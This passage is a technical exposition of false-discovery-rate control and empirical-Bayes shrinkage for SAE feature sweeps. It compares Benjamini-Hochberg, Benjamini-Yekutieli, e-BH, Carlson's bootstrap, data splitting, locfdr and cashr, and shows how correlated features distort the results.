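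Few sweeps meet that condition. Features that seldom fire on the same texts are negatively correlated. Researchers also use two-sided tests when they do not know the direction of an effect. A two-sided p-value is small for both large positive and large negative z-scores, so even positively correlated z-scores need not satisfy the condition.

For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the procedure still controlled the FDR for two-sided tests on normal z-scores with any correlation. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the tests are null, and a single random factor shifts the null z-scores in one direction and the real ones in the other. When the factor raises the real z-scores, the list grows and its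 cutoff loosens. It also shifts all the null z-scores away from zero, so more of them pass. With a target of 1% and enough tests, the FDR exceeds 1.04%.

That excess is tiny, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) constructs models in which the ratio of the FDR to its target keeps growing as the target falls. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper limit. For two-sided tests on normal z-scores, whatever their correlation and number,

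$$\mathrm{FDR} \le u\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{u}\right), \qquad u = e\,\pi_0\, q ,$$

as long as $u$ is below 1. In the running example this gives 62% for a target of 10%, and 12% for a target of 1%. Nobody has found a case nearly that bad. In a numerical example of Wei's with 200 correlated tests, the FDR was slightly below a target of 5% and 0.3% above a target of 0.5%, in relative terms.

Correlation therefore seems unlikely to push the FDR far above its target as long as the z-scores are close to normal, which they are not for features that rarely fire. But the FDR is an average over repetitions, and when features are correlated, the share of false discoveries on a single list can be far from that average.

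### Guarantees under any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a correction that works for every form of dependence. It runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a stricter target, $q/H_m$, where

$$H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m .$$

For 10,000 features, $H_m$ is about 9.8, so a researcher who wants an FDR of 10% has to run the procedure at 1.02%. In the running example, the list then contains 39 true features instead of 56. For normal z-scores, a researcher can use Wei's limit to set a slightly less strict target once a sweep has more than about 330,000 features.

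Another approach replaces p-values with e-values. As Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, define it, an e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is null. Large e-values are evidence against the null. Their e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and reports the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

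$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{qk} .$$

The proof takes a few lines. If the list has $R$ features, each has an e-value of at least $m/(qR)$, so $1/R$ is at most $q e_i/m$. Each null feature on the list adds $1/R$ to the share of false discoveries, and therefore

$$\text{share false} \le \frac{q}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{null}} e_i .$$

Each term in the sum has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most $q$ times the null proportion. Dependence makes no difference, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the FDR is still at most $q$ when some null e-values have expected values above 1, as long as the expected values of all the null e-values add up to no more than $m$.

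The Bayes factor $f_1/f_0$ is an e-value. As shown earlier, it averages 1 over null features whatever $f_1$ is, so a poor choice of $f_1$ reduces power but not validity. The researcher must fix $f_1$ in advance, however, for instance from a sweep on other texts. Without a Bayes factor, one can convert a p-value with a formula such as $p^{-1/2} - 1$, at a considerable loss of power. These are the expected results in the running example:

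| Rule | Smallest z-score listed | True | Null | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni at 5% | 4.56 | 30 | 0.05 | Any |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 3.42 | 56 | 6 | Independent or positive |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli at 10% | 4.11 | 39 | 0.4 | Any |
| e-BH at 10%, Bayes factors | 4.54 | 30 | 0.06 | Any |
| e-BH at 10%, converted p-values | 5.58 | 15 | 0.0002 | Any |

Even with the correct Bayes factors, e-BH finds no more true features than Bonferroni, and its actual FDR is about 0.2% when the target is 10%. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's FDR is often far below the target and that the loss of power has limited its use.

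For an ordinary sweep with trustworthy p-values, Benjamini-Yekutieli therefore looks like the better choice. Wang and Ramdas recommend e-values mainly when valid p-values are hard to obtain or when evidence is collected in stages. A researcher who collects a second, independent batch of texts can multiply each feature's two e-values and run e-BH on the products. The researcher can also apply e-BH to ablations, which remove a feature to see whether the model's output changes.

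### Allowing a fixed number of errors

Benjamini-Yekutieli and e-BH guard against the worst possible dependence, whereas Carlson estimates the dependence from the data. Carlson's method limits the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries, called the $k$-familywise error rate. Bonferroni controls this rate for $k = 1$, and a larger $k$ permits a longer list.

The cut comes from a multiplier bootstrap. Let $X_{ij}$ be text $i$'s contribution to the estimated effect of feature $j$, and let $\bar X_j$ be the average contribution. The program draws a random number $\xi_i$ from a standard normal distribution for each text and computes

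$$S_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\,(X_{ij} - \bar X_j)$$

for every feature. These simulated effects average zero, as if every feature were null. Because the same $\xi_i$ multiplies all the features of a text, they are correlated in the same way as the real estimates. The program divides each by its standard deviation, records the $k$-th largest in absolute value and repeats the process many times. The cut is the value that the $k$-th largest exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions. If at least $k$ features pass, the program computes a new cut that takes account of those already found, which may let more through.

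With independent features, raising $k$ from 1 to 5 would lower the cut in the running example from about 4.56 to 3.72. The list would then contain 48 true features and about 2 null ones.

Carlson's comparison of two versions of a message, mentioned earlier, comes from an experiment on political dissent. Participants saw a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, then explained in their own words why they thought that person had joined. In one version, the person had joined after reading an article on the subject, and in the other, before reading it. In the 2025 draft, Carlson made 2 discoveries with $k = 1$ and 11 with $k = 5$.

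For the longer list, the procedure guarantees that at most 5% of such studies would produce five or more false discoveries. Up to four of the eleven features (36%) may therefore be false without violating the guarantee, and the procedure does not identify which ones.

Carlson's draft of November 2026 repeats the analysis with a different SAE and adds other experiments:

| Texts compared | Texts | Features | Found with $k=1$ | Found with $k=5$ |
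|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about dissent, 2025 draft | 1,033 | 12,005 | 2 | 11 |
| Answers about dissent, 2026 draft | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Explanations of inflation, with or without an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation, after reading news on inflation or on tourism | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Work emails, with or without access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

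The new analysis of the dissent experiment uses fewer answers because it sets 15% of them aside to check the features' descriptions. All five features found with $k = 1$ concern articles or newspapers as sources. The longer list adds features described as responding to academic credentials and to being persuaded by arguments. The original researchers had needed further experiments to investigate these.

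Estimating the correlation gained little over Bonferroni in the two cases where Carlson reports both. It found 106 features in the first inflation experiment, compared with 97 for Bonferroni, and both methods found the same 3 in the second. Most of the extra discoveries came from allowing up to four errors.

The share of errors that tolerance allows depends on the length of the list. Four errors among 162 features are 2.5%, so the researcher could add the 13 next-strongest features and still be 95% confident that no more than 10% of the list is false, even if all 13 were null. With 15 features, four errors are 27%, so the $k = 5$ list cannot support a 10% limit.

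The theory also requires $k$ to be small. The proof replaces the $k$-th largest of thousands of averages with the $k$-th largest of as many correlated normal variables. For the error of this approximation to vanish in large samples, Carlson needs

$$\frac{k^8 \log^5(pn)}{n} \to 0 ,$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of texts (the full condition also includes a factor for heavy tails). Raising $k$ from 1 to 5 multiplies this quantity by about 390,000. In the dissent experiment it is above 900 even with $k = 1$, so the theorem offers little direct assurance at that sample size.

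Carlson tested the procedure on simulated versions of the first inflation experiment, assigning participants to the two groups at random so that every discovery was false. With 2,000 simulated datasets per setting, the error rate exceeded 5% only with 150 texts and $k = 1$. In most other settings the procedure was too strict, probably because rare features produce fewer extreme scores than the normal approximation assumes. Similar placebo tests on the dissent experiment showed no problem until $k$ passed 1,700. Results from the email experiment warrant more caution because its 138 texts are fewer than the smallest sample in the simulations.

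### Splitting the data

A simpler approach is to choose features on one part of the texts and test them on the rest. If the first part reduces 10,000 features to 50, the second part needs a correction for only 50 tests. The researcher can do anything with the first part, such as trying several pooling methods or discarding features with uninteresting descriptions, because none of it affects the p-values in the second. The second part also gives effect estimates for all 50 features that are free of the winner's curse. If the texts come from templates, all texts from the same template must go in the same part.

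Splitting the data reduces power because standard errors in each half are 1.4 times as large as in the full data. In the running example, the top 50 features in the first half would include about 35 true ones. Bonferroni at 5% in the second half would confirm 19 of them, compared with 30 when applied to all the features on all the texts. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would confirm about 30, or 38 if 150 features were selected in the first half, compared with 56 on all the texts. Correlation matters less after a split, since the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor for 50 tests is only 4.5.

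*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) follows this pattern with a method called HypotheSAEs. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selects features that predict an outcome and has a language model describe each one. It then tests whether the descriptions predict the outcome on held-out texts, so the final claim is about a quality readers can recognise in a text rather than an SAE feature. Carlson objects to selecting features by prediction because it gives researchers another choice to exploit and may discard features that have real effects but predict little. Training a new SAE also takes far more text than a typical survey provides.

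When data are plentiful, splitting them has almost no drawback. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a model that processes simulated signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They divided a million events into five separate sets: 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate features, 6% to test them and 2% for experiments on the model's behaviour. They fixed the criteria in advance. A primary candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 in the discovery set and had to keep its association when they compared events matched on other properties. They then tested each candidate on new events without changing any threshold.

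Of the 1,024 features, they list 13 leading candidates for identifying either events with almost no noise-prone signals or events dominated by them. Only two met the primary criteria, and a third qualified as a weaker, secondary feature. The primary feature for noise-prone events had an AUROC of 0.832 in the discovery set and 0.840 in the test set, with no sign of a winner's curse. With nearly 70,000 events in the discovery set, sampling error could hardly have produced even the rejected candidates' AUROCs of around 0.6. Those candidates failed because their associations were too weak or shrank after matching, which a data split alone would not have revealed.

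A split also uses the same SAE throughout, so it doesn't test whether a feature would reappear if the SAE were retrained. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained the SAE from four random starting points, a counterpart of the primary feature for low-noise events passed validation in three of them. The feature for noise-prone events passed only in the original SAE, although others had features with a similar response.

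## How correlated features distort the estimated null and the shrinkage

Ashr and locfdr pool the scores of all the features in a sweep. Pooling works when the scores are independent, because the errors in thousands of them average out. But a sweep scores every feature on the same texts, so a chance imbalance in those texts can shift thousands of scores together. The methods then attribute this shift to the true effects, and the fitted prior is wrong for every feature.

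### How one accident moves thousands of scores

Suppose the texts with the concept happen to be a little longer than the others, although the concept is unrelated to length. Features that fire more in long texts then score too high, and those that fire more in short texts score too low.

Let $x_{ij}$ be feature $j$'s pooled value in document $i$, and $c_i$ the document's label, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 over the $n$ documents. For a null feature,

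$$z_j \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,x_{ij}.$$

If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, products from different documents cancel on average, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Corr}(z_j, z_k) \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,x_{ik}.$$

The right-hand side is the correlation between the two features' activations across documents. Null features that fire in the same documents therefore tend to get similar z-scores, whatever the label.

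When the correlation comes from a shared factor such as length, we can write each null score as

$$z_j = \ell_j U + \varepsilon_j .$$

The loading $\ell_j$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and length, $U$ is the z-score of length itself in the same comparison, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the remaining error, with variance $1-\ell_j^2$. *Empirical Null Estimation via Adaptive Shifting and Tail Reconstruction* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) uses this model for null scores in general, with several unobserved factors. Over many repetitions of the study, $U$ and every null score follow a standard normal distribution. In any one sweep, though, all the features share a single value of $U$.

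Suppose that in the running example length explains a tenth of the variance of every null feature, and that half of these features rise with length and half fall. Any two null features then have a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1. These are the expected results of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a target of 10%, if the factor leaves the 200 true features alone:

| Value of $U$ | Variance of null z-scores | True features listed | Null features listed | Share false |
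|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 56 | 6 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 57 | 20 | 26% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 64 | 100 | 61% |

The share of false discoveries averages about 10% over all values of $U$, so the procedure meets its target. But in about one sweep in twenty, $|U|$ exceeds 2, and at least a quarter of the listed features are false discoveries.

Efron found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations of 2,700 null genes and 300 real ones, with null scores as correlated as those in a breast cancer study. With a target of 10%, the share of discoveries that were false averaged 9.1%. It averaged 3% in the 5% of simulations with the narrowest histograms and 29% in the 5% with the widest.

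$U$ is a z-score, so its spread is the same with 400 documents as with 400,000. More texts help only by making the true effects larger relative to the standard error.

### Which correlations matter

Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, build on a 2010 result by Schwartzman about the histogram of many correlated null scores. If each score is standard normal and each pair is jointly normal, the histogram is close to

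$$f(z) = \varphi(z) + \sum_{l=1}^{\infty} \frac{W_l}{\sqrt{l!}}\,\varphi^{(l)}(z),$$

where $\varphi^{(l)}$ is the $l$-th derivative of the standard normal density. The $W_l$ are random numbers that take one value per study. They average zero, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(W_l) = \text{average of } \rho_{jk}^{\,l} \text{ over all pairs of features,}$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the scores of features $j$ and $k$. The first derivative is $-z\varphi(z)$, so $W_1$ moves the histogram sideways. The second is $(z^2-1)\varphi(z)$, so a positive $W_2$ takes scores from the centre and puts them further out, while a negative one does the reverse. $W_3$ makes the histogram lopsided. Powers of a small correlation shrink quickly, so the first few terms usually dominate.

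The averages run over all pairs, and 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, so weak correlation among all the features distorts the histogram more than perfect correlation among a few. Sun and Stephens give the example of scores that come in identical pairs, each independent of the others. With 10,000 features, only 5,000 of the 50 million correlations are nonzero, the average of $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001, and the histogram looks normal.

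For the number of null features beyond a cut-off $c$ in either direction, the second term matters most. It gives a standard deviation of about

$$N\sqrt2\;c\,\varphi(c)\,\alpha,$$

where $N$ is the number of null features and $\alpha$ is the root-mean-square correlation, the square root of the average $\rho^2$. Of 10,000 null features, 124 should have z-scores beyond 2.5. If they are independent, the count varies with a standard deviation of 11. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives

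$$10{,}000 \times 1.414 \times 2.5 \times 0.0175 \times 0.1 = 62 .$$

A count of 186 is only one standard deviation above average for these correlated features, but it would be more than five above average if the features were independent. An $\alpha$ of just 0.018 is enough to double the variance. If the features came in identical pairs, the standard deviation would rise only from 11 to 16, and reaching 62 would take groups of about 30 identical features.

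The deviations are also lopsided. In the example with length as the shared factor, the count is 84 when $U$ is 0 and 250 when $U$ is 2. Since $U$ lies between −1 and 1 in 68% of sweeps, the histogram is usually a little too narrow and occasionally much too wide.

A wide histogram distorts shrinkage. When $U$ is 2, the null scores have variance 1.3. Ashr fixes the error variance at 1, so it fits the excess as real effects, for example by assigning a small effect to nearly every null feature. The estimated null proportion and the lfdr then fall sharply. When the histogram is too narrow, ashr instead shrinks moderate real effects too far. Sun and Stephens ran ashr and three similar programs on five simulated datasets with a true null proportion of 0.6. All four programs did reasonably well on the dataset with independent errors. On the four with correlated errors, they misjudged the spread of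 the true effects in the direction expected from the histogram's width, and their estimates of the null proportion were especially poor.

### The empirical null

To correct for this, Efron estimates the null distribution from the sweep as well. Most features are null and most real effects lie away from zero, so the centre of the histogram should show how null features behaved in this study. Efron calls this the zero assumption. Locfdr can then replace the standard normal with an empirical null, a normal distribution with mean $\delta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$.

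One way to fit it uses the fact that the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola:

$$\log\{\pi_0 f_0(z)\} = \text{constant} - \frac{(z-\delta_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} .$$

The program smooths the histogram, takes its logarithm and fits a parabola near zero. The parabola's curvature gives $\sigma_0$, the position of its peak gives $\delta_0$, and its height gives $\pi_0$. A second method uses only the scores inside a central interval and fits a truncated normal distribution by maximum likelihood. Both methods require signed scores. Strimmer (2008), in *A unified approach to false discovery rate estimation*, gives this as a reason to run such analyses on z-scores instead of p-values, since a p-value is already calculated from the theoretical null.

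The choice of null can decide a study's outcome. Efron compared seven breast cancer patients with one inherited mutation and eight with another, across 3,226 genes. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% found 107 genes with the standard normal null and none with the empirical null. In a comparison of four men with HIV and four without, the histogram was narrower than the standard normal, with $\sigma_0$ about 0.75, and the empirical null raised the count from 22 genes to 180. Fitting a standard normal curve to the centre of that histogram gave an impossible null proportion of 1.20.

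The empirical null's extra flexibility makes the results less precise. In Efron's simulation with 1,500 tests, lfdr estimates at a z-score of 3 had a typical error of about 8% with the theoretical null and 25% with the empirical one. Efron traces nearly all of the increase to estimating $\delta_0$ and $\sigma_0$.

A more serious weakness is that correlation displaces scores mostly into the shoulders of the histogram, at moderate distances from zero, whereas a wide normal curve would also put more of them in the tails. Few displaced scores reach the tails because every term in Schwartzman's expansion contains $\varphi(z)$, which falls off very fast. Sun and Stephens show a set of 10,000 null gene scores whose centre resembles a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.6. A true normal distribution of that width would put 43 of them past the Bonferroni threshold, but none passed it.

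The running example shows the consequences. These are the lfdrs when $U$ is 2, first with a standard normal null and $\pi_0 = 0.98$, then with the true distribution of the null scores, and finally with a parabola fitted at zero:

| z-score | Standard normal null | True null in this sweep | Normal curve fitted at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.21 |

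With the standard normal null, a researcher sees more scores near 3 than chance should produce and concludes that most of them are real. The fitted normal curve is too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.28 compared with 1.14 for the null scores themselves, so a researcher using it would dismiss scores of 4 that are probably real. The fit also implies a null proportion of 1.06, and an estimate above 1 is a sign that the assumed shape is wrong. Locfdr fits a wider stretch of the histogram and would do somewhat better.

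### Modelling correlated noise with cashr

Sun and Stephens combine Schwartzman's expansion with ashr in an R package called cashr, for "correlated adaptive shrinkage". The model for each feature is

$$\hat\beta_j = \beta_j + s_j Z_j ,$$

where the true effect $\beta_j$ comes from ashr's prior, a spike at zero plus normal distributions of various widths. The errors $Z_j$ all come from one distribution,

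$$f(z) = \varphi(z) + \sum_{l=1}^{10} \frac{\omega_l}{\sqrt{l!}}\,\varphi^{(l)}(z),$$

whose weights $\omega_l$ are the values that Schwartzman's random numbers happened to take in this sweep. Ashr is the special case in which every $\omega_l$ is zero. Treating correlated errors as independent draws from $f$ may seem contradictory, but the correlation acts on the results through the shape of the realised histogram. Once the program has estimated that shape, it can handle each feature separately.

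The program first works out how likely each estimate is under every combination of a prior component $k$ and a derivative $l$. Adding a normal effect to an error of known shape gives another curve of the same family, so there is an exact formula:

$$L_{jkl} = \frac{s_j^{\,l}}{(\sigma_k^2+s_j^2)^{(l+1)/2}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{l!}}\;\varphi^{(l)}\!\left(\frac{\hat\beta_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+s_j^2}}\right).$$

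It then chooses the prior weights $\pi_k$ and the noise weights $\omega_l$ together, to maximise

$$\sum_j \log \sum_k \pi_k\Big(L_{jk0} + \sum_{l=1}^{10}\omega_l L_{jkl}\Big) + \lambda_0\log\pi_0 - \sum_{l=1}^{10}\gamma_l|\omega_l| .$$

The term in $\pi_0$ favours a large null proportion, as in ashr. The last term keeps the noise close to standard normal unless the data support a departure from it. It applies only to even values of $l$, which make the histogram wider or narrower. The value of $\gamma_l$ doubles from 20 for the second derivative to 40 for the fourth and so on, because high powers of a correlation ought to be small. The program also requires $f$ to be non-negative on a fine grid, since $f$ is a density.

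Finding the best prior weights with the noise weights fixed is a convex problem, and so is finding the best noise weights with the prior weights fixed. The program alternates between the two problems until neither set of weights changes. It then applies Bayes' rule as ashr does, with $f$ in place of the normal density, and returns a shrunken effect, an lfdr and an lfsr for each feature. This takes about six seconds for 10,000 features on a desktop computer, and the researcher does not have to supply any correlations.

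The program can separate noise from signal because correlation widens the histogram's shoulders but leaves its tails short, while sizeable real effects lengthen the tails. According to Sun and Stephens, correlation alone is unlikely to produce a normal-shaped histogram with a standard deviation above about 1.4. Weak effects spread over thousands of features are harder to tell apart from correlation because they also widen the shoulders.

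Kim and colleagues study a related problem with methods that fit a flexible null only to the centre of the histogram. Different weights on the derivatives can give almost the same curve in the centre but very different tails, and the tails determine the p-values. Their method, TRAIL, discards the largest scores, simulates replacements from the current estimate of the null and refits. Each round, it keeps another block of simulated scores, working outwards from the cut-off, so that errors near the cut-off do not keep feeding back into the fit. They prove that the false discovery rate reaches its target as the number of tests grows, under conditions that include a factor model for the null scores. In 48 studies of coronary artery disease, TRAIL made more discoveries on average than other empirical null methods. It is designed for one-sided tests and returns p-values, so estimating shrunken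 effects still requires something like cashr.

### Results on gene expression data

Sun and Stephens tested cashr on errors with realistic correlations. They took the activity of 10,000 genes in 119 samples of human liver, repeatedly drew two groups of five samples at random, and computed a z-score for each gene. The groups differed only by chance, so every gene was null. In some draws the histogram of z-scores was much wider than a standard normal curve, and in others it was narrower or lopsided.

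They then used these z-scores as errors and added true effects from six distributions, with null proportions of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. They ran 1,000 simulations for each distribution and set every method to target a false discovery rate of 10%. The average share of false discoveries for Benjamini-Hochberg never exceeded 10%. Ashr had the highest average, but it stayed below 20% in every setting.

In single datasets, the share of false discoveries was much further from the 10% target. When the errors were widely spread, Benjamini-Hochberg, qvalue and ashr often produced lists with far more than 10% false discoveries, and when the errors were bunched together, they were too strict. Locfdr was too strict when the errors were widely spread and missed many true effects. Cashr's lists were closest to the 10% target in all 18 settings, measured by root-mean-square distance, and ashr was the only method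 that sometimes found more true effects.

No method did particularly well in the setting most like a sweep for a rare concept, where 99% of the genes were null. With normally distributed effects, only about three of the 10,000 genes had a true effect larger than 4.3 standard errors. Cashr was still slightly closer to the target than Benjamini-Hochberg.

Two real studies show how much can depend on the treatment of correlation. The first compares bone marrow or blood samples from 47 patients with one type of leukemia and 25 with another. The second compares the left and right ventricles of embryonic mouse hearts, with two pooled samples from each side. These are the numbers of genes each method declared significant at 10%:

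| Method | Leukemia (7,128 genes) | Mouse hearts (17,191 genes) |
|---|---|---|
| ashr | 3,346 | 17,191 |
| qvalue | 1,972 | 6,502 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 1,579 | 4,130 |
| cashr | 385 | 0 |
| locfdr | 282 | 0 |

Ashr can call every mouse gene significant only if it estimates that at most about 10% of the genes are null. The histogram was wide, and ashr modeled the width as small real effects across the genes, so even genes with z-scores near zero got a low lfdr. The lfsr for those genes would have been higher.

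Cashr attributed most of the width to correlation. It estimated that 12% of the mouse genes have a real effect, but that 99% of those effects are less than a 1.2-fold change in activity, and no gene had an lfdr below 0.80. The true effects are unknown, but the shape of the histogram supports cashr because the excess lies in the shoulders and the tails are short. Locfdr gave the same result, but its null curve fitted the tails badly and its estimated null proportion was 1.08. With only two samples in each group, a difference in sample preparation could also have shifted many genes at once, and cashr does not correct for that.

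The leukemia histogram was wide in both the shoulders and the tails, which suggests some strong real effects. Locfdr fitted a null with a standard deviation of 1.58, which is probably too wide to be explained by correlation alone. Cashr found 37% more genes than locfdr.

Cashr has not been proven to control false discoveries. It also assumes that each null score is standard normal over repeated studies, so it does not correct a sweep whose standard errors are wrong because the analysis treated tokens or templates as independent samples.

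### Do SAE features share common factors?

No one seems to have published the root-mean-square correlation of SAE features across documents, but their sparsity is a reason to expect it to be low. Two features that each fire in 1% of documents, and never in the same one, have a correlation of only −0.01, and most pairs in a large SAE are probably close to that.

Pooling can raise the figure. Consider a feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000, in a collection where half the texts have 200 tokens and half have 1,000. It fires at least once in 18% of the short texts and 63% of the long ones. If the researcher records only whether each feature fired in a text, two such features related only through length have a correlation of 0.21. All these correlations are positive, so if $U$ is 1 for length, the scores of all such null features shift upwards by nearly half a standard error. For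 features that fire on one token in 10,000, the correlation is only 0.03. Averaging over tokens would remove this effect of length.

Topics have a milder effect. Suppose the documents cover ten equally common topics, and each feature fires in 30% of the documents on one topic and 2% of the rest. Two features then have a correlation of 0.15 if they share a topic and −0.02 if they don't, and the root-mean-square correlation across all pairs is 0.05. The number of null features beyond 2.5 has a standard deviation of about 34 instead of 11. A concept label that mixes chat transcripts, computer code and news articles could produce stronger factors, because format affects many features.

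Some SAE features appear to track shared factors directly. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features (those that fire on more than 10% of tokens), mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some groups of these features follow a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or text, its part of speech, or the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Others stay on for long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes. When they trained a new SAE on activations with the dense features' directions removed, almost no dense features appeared. The shared signals therefore come from the model rather than from SAE training.

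Most of the very dense features come in opposed pairs, in which one feature fires for one end of a scale and its partner fires for the other. By themselves, these pairs hardly affect the histogram, like the identical pairs in Sun and Stephens's example. The risk of distortion comes from ordinary features that carry a little of the same signal. Dense features could reduce that risk by absorbing a signal that the SAE would otherwise have spread over thousands of other features, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did not measure this. Dense features also matter little when a sweep records only whether a feature fired in a document, because a feature that fires on a tenth of tokens fires in almost every document.

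Cagnetta and Acevedo found a sequence-wide component that grows with depth, which suggests that features could also be more strongly correlated in deep layers. If so, a researcher who fits a separate prior for each layer should expect the null distribution to differ by layer too.

If the researcher suspects factors but cannot name them, it is possible to estimate them. Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation*, do this for genes with a method called MOUTHWASH. It estimates each gene's effect in the ordinary way, subtracts that effect from the data and runs a factor analysis on what remains, which gives the loadings. It then fits

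$$\hat\beta_j = \beta_j + \hat{\boldsymbol\ell}_j^{\top}\mathbf u + \text{error},$$

choosing the factor values $\mathbf u$ and ashr's prior together. The model has more unknowns than estimates, and what makes it solvable is ashr's assumption that most true effects are near zero. A shift that follows the loadings across thousands of genes then looks like a factor and not like thousands of real effects. Cashr, by contrast, uses only the histogram and cannot tell which features a factor pushed up. Where factors explain much of the correlation, removing them should also improve the ranking, which cashr leaves largely as it was when the standard errors are similar.

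### Splitting documents at random

A researcher can check for all of this before using any labels. The check repeats Sun and Stephens's liver experiment with text:

1. Take documents of the same kind and length as those in the sweep, and pool the activations in the same way.
2. Split the documents at random into two groups of the same sizes as in the real comparison. If they come from templates, keep each template whole.
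3. Compute every feature's z-score with the code for the real sweep, and record the histogram and the number of z-scores beyond 2.5.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times with new splits.

Because there is no concept to find, the histogram averaged over all splits should be standard normal. If it is too wide, the standard errors are too small, perhaps because the code treats tokens as independent. If it has a spike at zero and hardly any tails, the sweep probably includes too many features that rarely fire.

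The variation between splits shows how correlated the features are. With 10,000 features, a standard deviation of about 11 in the count beyond 2.5 means that the features are effectively independent and ashr's assumption is reasonable. A standard deviation of 63 implies a root-mean-square correlation of $\sqrt{63^2-11^2}/620$, or 0.1. In the liver data, the histogram averaged over 10,000 repetitions was almost exactly standard normal, although single histograms varied enormously. That variation disappeared when Sun and Stephens drew new groups for each gene separately, which breaks the correlation between genes. In a sweep, shuffling each feature's values independently also removes the variation, which confirms that correlation is the cause.

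The researcher can also compute the root-mean-square correlation directly. *On the Choice and Number of Microarrays for Transcriptional Regulatory Network Inference* uses Efron's theorem that, in a table standardised along both rows and columns, correlations between genes have the same average and variance as correlations between experiments. With 10,000 features and 400 documents, the researcher can therefore compute the 79,800 correlations between documents instead of the 50 million between features. Sampling noise adds $1/(n-1)$ to the mean square correlation between features, where $n$ is the number of documents. With 400 documents, independent features would give a measured root-mean-square correlation of 0.05, and a measured value of 0.11 corresponds to a true value of about 0.1.

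Unlabelled documents are usually plentiful, but they have to resemble the labelled ones. If the labelled documents in a sweep for positive sentiment are film reviews, a random sample of web pages would exaggerate the correlation between features, because web pages vary more in format.

### What shuffled labels can show

The researcher can do the same with the sweep's own data by shuffling the real labels among the documents. This preserves the correlations between features, their firing rates and their skewed distributions, so the spread of results across shuffles shows how far chance could have moved the whole list. If 40 or more features pass the cut in 5% of shuffles, a list of 60 could contain many null features, even though only eight pass in the average shuffle.

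Pooling the shuffles into a single null distribution discards that information. Each shuffle draws a new value of $U$, and over many values the null scores come out standard normal. In the breast cancer data, where the z-scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, Efron's permutation null was almost exactly standard normal. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) warns that a permutation null will not reveal the effects of correlation. Replacing the theoretical null with the pooled shuffles corrects for odd distributions but not for the error from correlation.

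The shuffles are more useful if the researcher keeps only those that resemble the real sweep. If the shared factor is document length, the researcher can compute $U$, which is the z-score of length in the real comparison. Suppose it is 2. About 4% of shuffles have a $U$ between 1.8 and 2.2 in absolute value, so 5,000 shuffles provide roughly 200 that match. In the running example, the matching shuffles have an average of about 20 null features beyond a z-score of 3.36, compared with eight across all shuffles. If the factor is unknown, the researcher can match on the width of the central part of the histogram instead.

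Matching on width has a drawback because real effects also widen the histogram. In the simulations in *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation*, Efron's measure of excess width was almost always positive. It rose sharply with the share of genes that truly differed, but its average did not change with the strength of the correlation. With 2% real effects, the center of the histogram hardly changes, but with 20%, the matched shuffles would be too wide and the resulting list too short.

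Shuffling the labels also assumes that the documents are interchangeable, and the shuffled results don't show when they aren't. In the breast cancer study, measurements from the first four patients with one of the mutations were strongly correlated with each other, and so were those from the last four. The patients in each group had the same real label, but shuffling split them between the two labels, so the shuffled results didn't reveal the problem. The same can happen in a sweep if all the texts with the concept come from two or three sources.

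## Redundant features and tests that condition on the others

The methods so far treat each feature as a separate candidate, even when a shared factor shifts many scores together. But an SAE can split one concept across several features, or one feature can represent part of what another would otherwise represent. The number of features on a list then differs from the number of findings, and a feature's measured effect depends on which other features the SAE learned.

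### One concept, several features

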